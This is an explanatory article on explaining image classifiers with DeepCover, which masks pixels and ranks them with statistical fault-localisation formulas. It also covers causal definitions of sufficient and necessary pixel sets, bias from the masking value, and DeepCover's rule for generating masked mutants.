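# Explaining image classifiers with pixel subsets found by masking and statistical fault localisation

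## Image classifiers, masking, and fault localisation in software

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and outputs a label such as "ladybug" or "salt shaker". The picture is a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. A common size is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. The network computes a score for every class and outputs the one with the highest score, called the top class. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare classifiers, usually have 1,000 classes.

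An image classifier gives a label without reasons. Its network has millions of numerical weights, set by automatic training, and reading them tells a person very little about why it labelled a particular photograph a ladybug. One way to investigate without looking inside the network is to hide part of the picture, run the classifier again and see whether the label changes. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Statistical Fault Localisation*, treated this as a ranking problem already familiar to programmers, who use statistical fault localisation to rank the lines of a faulty program by how strongly their execution is associated with failing tests. Their tool, DeepCover, hides parts of an image many times, ranks the pixels with the same formulas, and then adds pixels in order of rank until those pixels alone produce the original label.

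### Explaining one decision from outside

DeepCover explains one classification at a time, and it works on a finished classifier that was not designed to be explainable. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) call these two features "local" and "post hoc" in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in June 2026. They call a method black-box when it has no access to the network's architecture, internals or gradients (a gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input number changes). The user of such a method can send in images and read the outputs, and a proprietary system may return only the name of the top class. They give healthcare as an example of a field where closed, proprietary networks are common.

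Black-box methods take more computing time than Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient and needs a single backward pass through the network. A black-box method has to run the classifier on every altered image, and the first version of DeepCover made 2,000 altered images for each original.

Tools also differ in their output, which affects whether anyone can check it. Most produce a heat map, which gives every pixel a score and is drawn over the image with high scores in hot colours. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), for instance, dims random combinations of pixels and records the classifier's confidence in the label each time. A pixel's score is the average confidence over the masks that left it visible. This definition is exact but specific to RISE. LIME, another widely used tool, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and displays that model's weights. Chockler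 and colleagues point out that heat maps from LIME and RISE can't be compared directly, because the two tools share no definition of an explanation. A heat map also gives no cutoff score for deciding which pixels are enough for the label. If the ladybug's head is red on the map and the leaf beneath it yellow, nobody can tell from the colours whether the head alone would have been enough.

A subset of pixels can be tested directly by replacing all the other pixels with a masking value, such as black, and running the classifier. If the classifier still returns the original label, the subset is sufficient. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a ladybug for which their tool found a sufficient subset in less than 1% of the image; at 224 by 224 pixels, 1% would be about 500 pixels. Unlike a heat map, a subset does not rank its pixels, and the same image may well contain several sufficient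 subsets. A heat map is easy to turn into a subset by adding pixels from the hottest down until the original label returns. DeepCover builds its subsets this way from its own pixel ranking.

### Finding a bug by counting

The ranking comes from software testing, where the procedure is simple enough to do by hand. *Doric* (Landsberg and Barr, 2018) uses a small program that reads three numbers, `in1`, `in2` and `in3`, and should store the smallest in `least` and the largest in `most`. The program sets both variables to `in1`, updates them with four conditional assignments, and then checks that `least` is no greater than `most`. One of the assignments has a bug. When `in2` is smaller than `least`, the program stores `in2` in `most` instead of `least`.

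Take the test with inputs 1, 0 and 2. Both variables start at 1. Since 2 is greater than 1, statement u2 raises `most` to 2. Since 0 is less than 1, statement u3 runs, and it sets `most` to 0 when it should have set `least` to 0. The program ends with a smallest value of 1 and a largest value of 0, so the test fails, and the programmer notes that u2 and u3 ran while u1 and u4 did not. The inputs (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 2) also fail. The inputs (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2) pass. Adding up the notes for all five tests gives four counts per statement:

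| Statement | Runs if | Failing tests that ran it | Failing tests that skipped it | Passing tests that ran it | Passing tests that skipped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1: `most = in2` | `most < in2` | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| u2: `most = in3` | `most < in3` | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| u3: `most = in2` (the bug) | `least > in2` | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| u4: `least = in3` | `least > in3` | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A formula turns each row into a single number, the suspiciousness score. Dozens of such formulas exist, but in this example the ranking is clear almost without one. Statement u3 ran in every failing test and in no passing one, so it goes to the top of the list. Statement u1 shows the reverse pattern and goes to the bottom, with u2 and u4 tied in between. A programmer reading down the list finds the bug in the first statement.

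The passing tests matter as much as the failing ones. *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that computes a fee, with a wrong multiplier in one branch. Both failing tests ran the faulty line, but they also ran the program's last line, `return fee`, as every test must. The two lines can be distinguished only because the three passing tests ran the last line and skipped the faulty one.

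On real programs the results are much weaker. The idea became popular with Tarantula, a 2002 tool that coloured source lines by their scores, and researchers have been varying the formula ever since. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, ran five established formulas on 310 real bugs in Python projects. The official fix had changed the top-ranked line in only 15.3% of cases, and at least one of the top ten lines in 47.3%. A large part of the problem is scarce evidence. For 72% of the bugs only one test failed, and a record of which lines ran cannot distinguish between the many lines that test executed.

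Another problem is that whether a statement runs depends on other statements, which may be the ones at fault. *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) describes a bug in Google's Closure Compiler, where a programmer had written "less than" instead of "less than or equal to" in a condition. Of 6,050 tests, two failed. Two of the best formulas gave the faulty condition the same score as 23 other variables and conditions and put it in 17th place, because correct code in the same branch ran whenever the faulty condition did. Statisticians call this confounding, where a common cause makes two things occur together although neither causes the other.

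### From statements to pixels

When the procedure is applied to images, pixels correspond to statements, and mutants, which are copies of the image with some pixels masked, correspond to test runs. A pixel left unmasked in a mutant corresponds to a statement that the test executed. The test's outcome corresponds to whether the label survives, meaning that the classifier gives the mutant the same top class as the original image. Each pixel then has four counts: the number of mutants in which it is unmasked and the number in which it is masked, each split by whether the label survived. A pixel that matters for the label should tend to be unmasked when the label survives and masked when the label changes.

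The most obvious weakness of the analogy is that the classifier may have made no mistake. A programmer looks for the cause of a failure, but a DeepCover user may start from a photograph of a ladybug that the network has correctly labelled "ladybug". In that case, "suspiciousness" is an odd name for the score, because a high value does not mean that the pixel is at fault.

A bug has a location, and the fix reveals it, so Smytzek and Zeller could count how often a formula found it. If a program has just one bug, every failing test must have executed it, and Landsberg and Barr describe a class of formulas that use this fact. In an image, there may be no pixel that every surviving mutant has to contain, because a network might recover the label "cat" from the face alone and equally from the paws and tail. A photograph also has no list of the pixels that a correct explanation should name, unless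 somebody has prepared one in advance.

Images are easier in another respect, because the experimenter chooses which pixels to keep, while a programmer mostly has to rely on existing tests. In the Python study, the typical bug from the Ansible project came with 571 executable lines and 54 tests, one of which failed. Anyone with access to an image classifier can make thousands of mutants of an image and keep going until both outcomes are well represented.

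The choice also deals with much of the confounding. Küçük and colleagues note that when an investigator assigns treatments at random, the difference between group averages is an unbiased estimate of the average causal effect. Fault localisation usually lacks this advantage, they add, because nobody assigns statements to runs at random. Masks can be assigned that way. Chockler and colleagues also stress that masking one pixel leaves the values of all the others unchanged, whereas skipping an assignment in a program can change which branches run afterwards. So if a tool draws its masks at random, the four counts come closer to measuring what a pixel contributes than the same counts do for a line of code. This advantage extends only as far as the masks are random, and the counts still estimate an average over whatever else the masks hid, so a pixel that matters only in combination with certain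 others can get a middling score.

Other fields have recently borrowed the same counts, mostly for uses closer to their original purpose. Kanwal and colleagues divide the space around a robot arm into small cubes and rank the cubes by how often the arm passed through them in failed attempts at a task. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) applies the idea to systems of several cooperating AI agents to find which one caused a failure. Both applications have a real failure to explain, unlike ordinary image classification.

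### Other meanings of "mutation"

Programmers used the word "mutant" for an altered program long before pixel masking was used to explain image classifiers. Mutation-based fault localisation uses these altered programs, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *FLIMs*. The method runs the tests on the original program, then makes small changes to the statements that failing tests executed, such as turning `a < b` into `a > b`. It runs the tests again on each mutant and records which results differ. The usual kinds of formula give each mutant a score, and each statement's score is computed from those of its mutants, for instance as their average or maximum. Researchers developed this approach because, as Li, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *DeepFL*, a statement can run during a failing test without contributing to the failure, and changing the statement is a way to check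 whether it contributed.

Masking an image is also an intervention, so the shared word is not wholly misleading. But masking changes the input and leaves the classifier, which corresponds to the program under test, unchanged. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) instead mutates the network itself, using 79 kinds of change to a trained model to find mistakes in how it was built, such as a missing layer.

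*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) is easy to confuse with DeepCover because the names are similar and both apply some of the same formulas to neural networks. DeepFault scores neurons, the small computing units inside the network. It counts how often each neuron was active, and how often inactive, when the network's decision was right and when it was wrong. A neuron that is active mainly during wrong decisions probably has badly trained weights. DeepFault is a white-box method, since it needs to read the activity inside the network, and it looks for actual defects. DeepCover ranks only input pixels, which DeepFault leaves out of its ranking because it treats them as correct by construction.

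### From PROTOZOA to DeepCover

Youcheng Sun, Hana Chockler, Xiaowei Huang and Daniel Kroening first posted the method as a preprint in August 2019, with a tool named PROTOZOA. They presented it as the first use of spectrum-based fault localisation (another name for the statistical kind) to explain the outputs of deep neural networks. The tool offered four formulas, and they ran the experiments on a laptop. They compared it only with SHAP, which scores pixels using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. They acknowledged the lack of any ground truth as a weakness and used substitute measures, mainly the size of the subset that each ranking led to.

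Sun and colleagues renamed the tool DeepCover in the version they published a year later, at the European Conference on Computer Vision in August 2020. They also widened the comparison to Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP, RISE and Extremal, and added images with known ground truth. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) introduces ReX as "formerly DeepCover", although ReX ranks pixels by a causal measure, responsibility, instead of the fault-localisation formulas.

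## When a set of pixels is enough for the classification

DeepCover outputs a set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to assign the original label when the other pixels are masked. Whether this set explains the label depends on what replaces the other pixels and on whether the classifier would still assign the label if the set itself were masked. Researchers treat these two points differently, and their definitions select different pixels in the same image.

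A toy example makes the definitions easy to compare. A photograph of a ginger cat has only four pixels, one each for the ear, nose, tail and paw, and all are orange. Pixels in general can be orange, black or brown. If any pixel is brown, the classifier outputs "dog". Otherwise, it outputs "cat" if the ear and nose are both orange or the tail and paw are both orange, and "blanket" if neither pair is. Its confidence in "cat" is 80% for the photograph, 75% for the ear and nose with the other two pixels black, and 55% for the tail and paw with the other two black.

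### Sufficient, minimal and not obvious

Sun and colleagues defined an explanation as a minimal set of the image's pixels that is "sufficient" for the classification, meaning that the network still gives the classification when every other pixel takes the background colour. In the cat photograph, with black as the background colour, two sets fit the definition: the ear and nose, and the tail and paw. Any three of these pixels are also sufficient, but not minimal, because they include one of the two pairs.

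The definition is loosely based on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of explanation, which builds on their theory of actual causality, or what it means for one particular event to cause another. Sun and colleagues took three conditions from it: an explanation is a sufficient cause of the outcome; it is minimal, with nothing irrelevant or redundant; and it is not obvious, meaning that the user could have imagined other explanations before hearing it. They left out everything that refers to causal models. They also left non-obviousness out of the formal definition, arguing that it holds for all but extremely trivial images, so DeepCover doesn't check it.

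### A switch for every pixel

Chockler and colleagues put the causal model back in. Their model has two layers: a switch for every pixel, and a single output, O, that depends on all the switches. A switch at 1 means that the pixel keeps its original colour, and a switch at 0 means that the masking value replaces it. If x is the image, v the list of switches and N the classifier, then

O = 1 if N(v ⊙ x) = N(x), and O = 0 otherwise,

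where v ⊙ x is the image with every switched-off pixel masked. The network's own layers do not appear, because someone who can only query the classifier knows nothing about them.

A "context" is a starting position of the switches. For a single-context explanation, every switch starts at 0, so the image is fully masked. The explanation is a set of pixels whose switches, when turned on, make O equal to 1, and no proper subset of it has the same effect. If the masking value is the background colour, this definition gives the same sets as the 2020 wording.

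The advantage of a single-context explanation is its formal link to actual causality. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, changing the event would have prevented the outcome (possibly with some other facts held as they were), and no smaller part of the event meets these conditions. Chockler and colleagues prove that a set of pixels is a single-context explanation exactly when masking those pixels is an actual cause of the label's absence in the fully masked image. In the toy example, the output is "blanket" when all four pixels are black. Restoring both the ear and nose changes it back to "cat", but restoring either one alone does not, so masking both is an actual cause of the output not being "cat".

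The proof assumes that the fully masked image has a different label from the original, since otherwise there is no missing label to account for. It also assumes that the switches are independent, so turning one on never changes another.

The equivalence applies to the black image, not the photograph. Blacking out the ear and nose in the photograph leaves the tail and paw, and the output is still "cat", so by the same definition the ear and nose together are not a cause of the label there. The ear and tail together are a cause, because blacking them out leaves only the nose and paw, which are not enough for "cat".

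### Other tests for the same pixels

The literature contains several other tests that a set of pixels might have to pass. They disagree even about four pixels:

| Test | Requirement | Smallest sets that pass in the cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The label survives when all other pixels are black | Ear and nose; tail and paw |
| Confident | Against black, the set keeps at least 90% of the original confidence | Ear and nose |
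| Guaranteed | The label survives whatever colours the other pixels take | All four pixels |
| Necessary | The label changes when only this set turns black | Ear or nose, together with tail or paw |
| Complete | The set is both sufficient and necessary | Any three pixels |

The 90% figure comes from Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020). *One Explanation is Not Enough* introduced their structured attention graphs, diagrams that show how a classifier's confidence falls as patches are removed from a region. They divided each image into 49 patches and looked for minimal combinations that kept more than 90% of the original confidence when the other patches were replaced with zeros or a heavily blurred copy of the image. For the cat, the threshold is 90% of 80%, or 72%. The tail and paw restore the label but fall short of the threshold, with a confidence of 55%.

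Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object that the threshold can also be too lenient. The user sets it as a fraction of the original confidence, and a region can meet it even when another class scores higher. At 90%, this can happen only if the original confidence was below about 56%, because 90% of anything higher is more than half. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use a ladybug photograph that a ResNet50 network labels with only 46% confidence. A region could keep 90% of that, about 41%, and another class could still score higher.

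Explanation methods based on formal logic set a much stricter requirement. An abductive explanation is a subset-minimal set of pixels that fixes the label whatever values the other pixels take. In the cat photograph, only the whole image qualifies, because any pixel left free could be brown. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) calls sufficiency against one fixed mask "baseline" sufficiency and describes two weaker forms of the abductive guarantee. A robust version can limit the other pixels to values within a fixed distance of the original image. A probabilistic version draws them at random and requires the label to stay the same with some minimum probability. If each free pixel has a one-in-ten chance of being brown, the ear and nose keep the label with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, which meets an 80%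 requirement but not a 90% one. Bassan and colleagues count Anchors, a 2018 tool that produces if-then rules, among the probabilistic methods.

Chockler and colleagues do not require a set of pixels to be sufficient regardless of the other pixels, because they think this gives much less intuitive results on images, as the output of Anchors shows. According to Kelly and Chockler, abductive explanations, which do require this, can be computed in practice only for linear or monotonic classifiers. In a monotonic image classifier, once a set of pixels has restored the label, revealing more of the image never changes it.

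Image classifiers are not monotonic, so adding pixels to a set that is enough for one label can change the label. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that a ResNet50 labels "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although the model labels the whole photograph "ladybug". "Sufficient" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, where something that is enough stays enough when more is added.

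Kelly and Chockler also define sufficiency over several contexts, such as different masks, and prove that if the contexts cover every possible image, the result is an abductive explanation. A set that works against several masks always contains, for each mask, a set that works against that mask alone. Their paper prints this inclusion in reverse, but the toy case is a counterexample to that version: only the full set of four pixels works against both black and brown masks, and it contains the ear and nose.

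### Whether the pixels also have to be necessary

None of the tests for sufficiency checks the label when the chosen pixels are masked and the rest of the image stays. The ear and nose are sufficient for "cat", but the classifier still outputs "cat" when they are masked. Kelly and Chockler call a minimal set necessary if masking it changes the label, and complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and no proper subset is both. Their algorithm takes pixels in ranked order and maintains two images, one that shows only the pixels taken so far and one that shows everything else. It stops when the first has the original label and the second does not. The second image's label can be informative. With the complete sets masked, the classifier labelled the ladybug photograph "leaf beetle" and a washbasin "toilet seat".

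Halpern's full definition requires an explanation to be sufficient in every context under consideration. Unlike the 2020 definition, it also has a necessity clause, which requires at least one part of the explanation to belong to an actual cause of the outcome. That cause may include things outside the explanation. When Mothilal and colleagues applied the definition to classifiers in 2021, they strengthened this clause to require that an actual cause lie entirely inside the explanation. Chockler and Halpern (2024) argue in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that this change leads to unreasonable results.

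Their example is an election with three voters, A, B and C, in which a candidate needs one vote and gets all three. "A voted for the candidate" is a natural explanation of the win, since A's vote guarantees it. It is not an actual cause of the win, because the candidate would have won without A. Under the stricter clause, only the three votes together explain the result. Halpern's clause accepts A's vote as an explanation because it is part of an actual cause consisting of all three. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a cat that a classifier could recognise from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Each of these sets seems an acceptable explanation, but none is one by itself under the stricter clause. In the toy photograph, the ear and nose satisfy Halpern's clause, because the ear and tail together are an actual cause of "cat", but they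 do not satisfy the stricter clause.

Chockler and Halpern also show when the clause can be dropped. If the pixels are causally independent, the contexts allow every combination of pixel values, and some combination gives a different label, then any minimal set that is sufficient in all contexts automatically satisfies Halpern's clause. This is the best defence of a definition that mentions only sufficiency and minimality, but it applies only to sets that are sufficient in all the contexts, and DeepCover tests just one. Chockler and Halpern write that the explanations most existing tools produce fit the full definition if the contexts are the original image and all its partial coverings. The ladybug image that was classified as a newt is a counterexample, because its sufficient set failed under one of these partial coverings.

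Necessity also makes it possible to explain an absence, such as when a classifier outputs "no tumor" for a brain scan. Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition covers this case unchanged. The sufficiency part identifies pixels whose values make "no tumor" highly probable, and the necessity part identifies pixels that would have to be different for the output to be "tumor". Because these conditions rarely hold without exception, Chockler and Halpern use a graded version that requires each part to hold only with a certain probability.

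The graded version can rate an uninformative explanation highly when the condition being looked for is rare. Almost all scans in a general population are free of tumours, so "no tumor" remains overwhelmingly probable when a single pixel is fixed at its observed value, and that pixel can score well as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern address this by computing the probabilities over patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and by requiring values very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites. If the size of the smallest possible tumour is known, the explanation could be a net of healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them.

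No tool they knew of could produce such an explanation. The black-box tools rank the pixels and then add them in order. But a tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so all pixels matter equally to "no tumor" and there is no obvious ranking to start from. DeepCover has the same limitation.

### Blank images, other masks and low confidence

Labels like "no tumor" raise a further difficulty, because a blank image may already get them. In the toy case, a picture with an orange nose and three black pixels gets the label "blanket", and so does a fully black one. Sun and colleagues wrote that an explanation cannot be empty, since too small a set would not be sufficient. Chockler and colleagues drop that claim and say that if the fully masked image already gets the label, the only explanation is the empty set. This answer is consistent and mildly useful, since it shows that "blanket" is the classifier's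 default. However, the published algorithms would not output the empty set. When DeepCover and ReX build the set from their finished rankings, both add the top-ranked pixel before they first test whether the label has returned, so they would normally present that one pixel as the explanation.

The masking value matters just as much. If the mask in the toy case is brown instead of black, with the same photograph and classifier, the ear and nose are no longer sufficient. Any masked pixel now makes the classifier output "dog", so only the whole image is sufficient. A mask also cannot hide pixels that already have the mask's colour. With a black mask, the dark parts of an animal stay in the picture whether or not the explanation includes them.

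In practice, the masking value is often a default. DeepCover uses the background colour. ReX sets masked values to 0 after the network's preprocessing, and Kelly and colleagues note that this does not necessarily mean black. Kelly and Chockler replace the single value with a masking function, so a user can lay the candidate pixels over another photograph. This makes the dependence on the mask explicit but does not determine which mask is right. A claim that a set is sufficient is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the mask.

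Low confidence is the remaining hard case. With 1,000 classes, an even split would give each class 0.1%, so the top class can have barely more than that. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that a ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with 60% confidence, but the sufficient set gets that label with only 4%. The set meets the definition, although the network barely favours one class over the others. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that such sets occur and leave open whether results stop being credible below some level of confidence.

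Kelly and Chockler let the user require a fraction δ of the original confidence as well as the original top class, which avoids the weakness of using a threshold alone. At the extreme, they look for a complete set with the same confidence as the full photograph. Averaged over three networks and their datasets, ReX's sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image, while matching the original confidence took about 53%. The washbasin needed 82%. A smaller complete set had already raised its confidence to about 76%, and the extra pixels brought it back down to the original 60%. The pixels that restore a label are evidently a small part of what determines the network's full output.

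### Masked images as unfamiliar input

Another objection applies whatever mask and threshold the user picks. Networks are trained on ordinary photographs, and an image that is 96% uniform colour is unlike any of them, or "out of distribution". The mask itself might therefore be causing the network's output.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the effect by blacking out square patches of ImageNet photographs and giving the results to a ResNet-50. This is a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. When they hid half of each image at random, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes that resemble a photograph full of black squares, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The label often changed even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once they had hidden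 a quarter of the image, the predictions were mostly unrelated to its content.

They then examined the consequences for LIME, which also works by masking. They produced LIME explanations with eight masking colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs. For the ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed barely more than random ones did. DeepCover also queries this kind of network with masked images, but the experiment did not include it.

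Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A network correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", and did so again from part of the relevant region. When they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible, it output "healthy". They measure this bias by comparing how often the network outputs each class on clean and on masked images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If a network outputs "healthy" on 50% of clean scans and 90% of masked ones, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A divergence of zero means the class frequencies are the same, although individual labels may still flip in both directions.

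The mask's bias can make a sufficient set larger or smaller. If black patches make a network favour "crossword puzzle", the set for a flatworm will probably be larger than it would be with a neutral mask, because its pixels have to outweigh that effect. If the mask favours the label being explained, as with "healthy" in the brain scans, the set will be too small or even empty. A small set, which the makers of these tools count as a merit, can therefore be a result of the mask's bias.

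*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) frames the objection around what people expect from an explanation. A different network, trained on masked images, might well have responded to them differently. Since the explanation of an ordinary network relies on inputs that its training did not prepare it for, the paper calls such explanations "socially misaligned", in the sense that people take them to mean something they do not.

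One way to reduce this bias is to use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and turns each into a separate token. An experimenter can then drop the tokens of a hidden region instead of painting it black. Jain and colleagues found that this largely removed the bias, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) similarly reports that transformers kept the right label on masked images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. But dropping tokens removes whole patches, not single pixels, and requires control over how the network runs. Jain and colleagues also reduced the bias in the ResNet by retraining it on images with half the patches missing. Bassan and colleagues train a network to output a sufficient set along with each label, which exposes it to masked images during training. However, retraining produces a different classifier, so it cannot be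 used to explain an existing one.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a method that needs much less computation. They leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its output scores, so that the corrected label for a masked image matches the label for the clean one. On medical benchmarks this often did as well as the more computationally intensive methods, so they conclude that the bias is often a superficial distortion of the output rather than a deep flaw. The correction is less convenient in DeepCover's usual setting because it needs the scores for all classes, which a proprietary system may not reveal, and has m² + m adjustable numbers for m classes, about a million for ImageNet. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes and suggest a sparser version. The resulting explanation also describes the corrected classifier, not strictly the original.

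### Sets that mean nothing to people

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a very similar kind of explanation, the sufficient input subset, almost a year before DeepCover's first preprint. Its method starts from the full input and removes features step by step, whereas DeepCover starts from nothing and adds them. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) used such subsets to look for faults in networks. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small photographs in ten classes, subsets averaging under 5% of the pixels were enough for at least 99% confidence. On ImageNet, about 9% was enough for 90% confidence. Most of these subsets looked like scattered dots. The subset for a pizza lay mainly on the plate and table, the one for a giant panda included bamboo, and the one for a traffic light consisted of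 sky.

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network treats pixels that mean nothing to a person as strong evidence for a class. Four people who saw 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images named the right class 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Networks trained on full images classified more than 92% of such subsets correctly.

These results could be another artefact of masking, so Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image, which made masked images the normal input. They then tested the networks on the selected 5% of unseen images. ResNet20, a small residual network, reached 92.5% accuracy, the same as with full photographs, but only 50% with a random 5% of the pixels. Inception v3, trained on 10% of the pixels of ImageNet photographs, reached 71%, against about 77% for a version trained on full images. They conclude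 that the subsets contain real statistical regularities of the benchmarks, which a network can exploit without recognising the object.

The test is good evidence that the subsets are informative, but the pattern of pixel positions may itself reveal the class, because the pixels for each image were selected to support the original network's predicted class. A new network could learn to classify from that pattern, whatever the colours of the pixels. Another result also suggests that a subset depends on the network as well as the picture. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 95% accuracy, while a second, with the same design and training data but a different random start, reached only 26% on them.

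Kelly and colleagues give a more optimistic reply to the out-of-distribution objection. They grant that virtually every mutant ReX makes is out of distribution, but point out that networks still classify these images sensibly. They add that the resulting sets almost always lie inside or overlap the area a person marked as the object. The first observation is weak evidence because the search stops only at a set that gets the original label. The overlap is better evidence, but touching the object is an easy standard to meet, and Carter and colleagues found the ImageNet subsets concentrated along the borders of the image, away from the object. The two groups used different networks and search methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

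On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, and took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet for all 15 networks they examined. A large ConvNext network, for example, needed 12% of the image on average when it was wrong and 7.5% when it was right. Different definitions of sufficiency may partly explain the disagreement, since Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the class rank first.

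The two sides agree that if a network relies on bamboo to recognise pandas, a faithful explanation has to show bamboo. A method that steers its output towards what people expect would hide the fault. Chockler and colleagues say that a good explanation should reveal the information the network uses, whether or not it is intuitive. This answers the complaint that the sets look strange, but it does not help a user decide whether a strange set reflects how the network handles ordinary photographs or how it reacts to the mask.

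### Whether pixels are independent

Chockler and colleagues also defend masking by treating pixels as causally independent, since hiding one leaves the others unchanged, however strongly neighbouring pixels are correlated in photographs of real objects. The classifier works on the array of numbers, not the scene behind it. They illustrate this with ImageNet photographs overlaid with random patches of colour, and argue that each is a valid image, much like a photograph in which something blocks the view.

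This justifies the two-layer model, in which each switch can be set independently. It does not answer the out-of-distribution objection, which is about how the network responds to an image, not whether the image is possible. A photograph with one coloured patch is also much closer to the training data than the small fragments on a uniform background that ReX and DeepCover produce.

Two years earlier, Chockler and Halpern had been less sure that pixels are independent. They imagined two pixels wired so that when the first is on, the second is forced off even if it has power. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is on. When both have power, the first is on and intuitively explains the label. But cutting its power would let the second come on, and the label would stay the same, so removing the supposed cause would not reveal it as the cause. They concluded that there may well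 be causal connections between pixels and that good explanations will need to take them into account.

The two positions are compatible if they apply to different questions. The device that produces the image couples its pixels, but once the array of numbers exists, an experimenter can change any entry without affecting the others. Independence is therefore a reasonable assumption when asking how a classifier responds to a given array, but not when asking what it would have output had the cat been born without a tail, since the fur and the background behind the tail would have looked different too. Chockler and colleagues name one exception, concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then derive the label from those. They write that assuming independence may give inaccurate results for these and other models that are claimed to learn causes.

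## Making masked copies and labelling them

DeepCover can rank an image's pixels only if some mutants keep the label and others lose it. The amount of masking needed for this varies by image, so DeepCover adjusts it while making the mutants.

### The generation rule

Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, published the rule as a short algorithm. It has three settings: σ, the fraction of pixels to mask; ε, the amount by which σ moves after each query; and m, the number of mutants to make. For an image of n pixels, the steps are:

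1. Start with an empty suite and a value of σ between 0 and 1.
2. Pick σ × n pixels at random, mask them, and add the resulting mutant to the suite.
3. Run the classifier on the mutant.
4. If the label changed, lower σ by ε, but not below 0. If it survived, raise σ by ε, but not above 1.
5. Go back to step 2 until the suite holds m mutants.

Sun and colleagues started from σ = 1/5 and used ε = 1/6 and m = 2,000 in their main experiments. They had picked these values by trial and error, and warned that the settings might be overfitted and might not suit every image. The first steps for an invented ladybug photograph of 224 by 224 pixels could look like this:

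| Mutant | Fraction masked (σ) | Pixels masked | Label | Next σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 10,035 | survives | 36.7% |
| 2 | 36.7% | 18,398 | survives | 53.3% |
| 3 | 53.3% | 26,761 | changes | 36.7% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 18,398 | changes | 20.0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 10,035 | survives | 36.7% |
| 6 | 36.7% | 18,398 | survives | 53.3% |
| 7 | 53.3% | 26,761 | changes | 36.7% |

Mutants 2 and 4 have the same number of masked pixels but different sets of them, so the classifier can assign the original label to one and not the other. The ranking depends on differences like this.

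The rule pushes the two outcomes towards equal numbers. Each survival raises σ by 1/6 and each change lowers it by 1/6. After S survivals and C changes, σ therefore equals 1/5 + (S − C)/6, if it has never hit the limits at 0 and 1. To stay within those limits, S − C can't exceed 4 or fall below −1. A suite of 2,000 can then have only 1,000, 1,001 or 1,002 survivals, with the rest being changes.

The argument fails in extreme cases. Suppose a network is so sensitive to scattered black dots that its label changes when only 3% of the pixels are masked. Then σ soon drops to 0, and the next mutant is an exact copy of the original. That copy keeps its label, so σ rises to 16.7%. The next mutant's label changes, and σ drops to 0 again. The suite ends up balanced, but half of it consists of unmasked copies and every masked mutant changes label, so the outcomes give no information about individual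 pixels.

The upper limit causes trouble when a blank image gets the same label as the original, such as "no tumor". If the label survives at every level of masking, σ reaches 1 at the sixth mutant and stays there, so the remaining 1,995 mutants are all the same blank image.

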